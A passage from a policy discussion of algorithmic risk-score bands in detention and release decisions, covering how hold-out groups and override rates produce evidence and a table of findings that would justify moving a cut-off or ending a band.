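The hold-out takes time to produce useful evidence. If the high band contains 500 people a year, 50 go to a judge. Suppose she releases 25 of them and 12 fail. The observed failure rate is 48 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 69 percent. The observed rate would also probably understate the risk of the whole band, because she chose whom to release.

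Override rates are available sooner, but a fall in them does not prove that decisions have improved. Vice reported that officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the decisions made by ICE's software in its first year, and that the rate fell to 7.6 percent after the agency changed the algorithm in 2014. An agency should record overrides by band, group, direction and official.

### When to move a cut-off or end a band

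Before the policy starts, an agency should decide which results would lead it to change the rule. Otherwise, it can explain away any bad result later.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| People just inside the low band fail more often than the chosen costs allow, by more than chance would explain | Lower the low cut-off |
| Judges release nearly everyone just above the low cut-off, and those people fail less often than the costs allow | Raise the low cut-off |
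| Judges release most of the hold-out group, and those people seldom fail | Raise the high cut-off or end the high band |
| Judges release only a few of the hold-out group, but those few fail much less often than the band's estimated risk | Replace a mandate with a presumption, so that judges can make exceptions |
| A trial shows that the band's action prevents too few failures to justify its harm | End the band or change the action, even if the score is calibrated |
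| At the same score, one group fails much less often than others | Correct the score, and suspend any detention or refusal based on it until then |
| Scores cluster beside a cut-off | Correct the records and the data-entry process before moving the cut-off |
| A trial finds that judges are as consistent and at least as accurate without the rule | End the band, unless it saves enough time or money to justify keeping it |

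The low band can stay in force while the agency collects this evidence, because its mistakes soon become visible. A high band that requires officials to detain people or refuse them something should expire on a fixed date unless evidence from a trial or a hold-out group supports renewing it.
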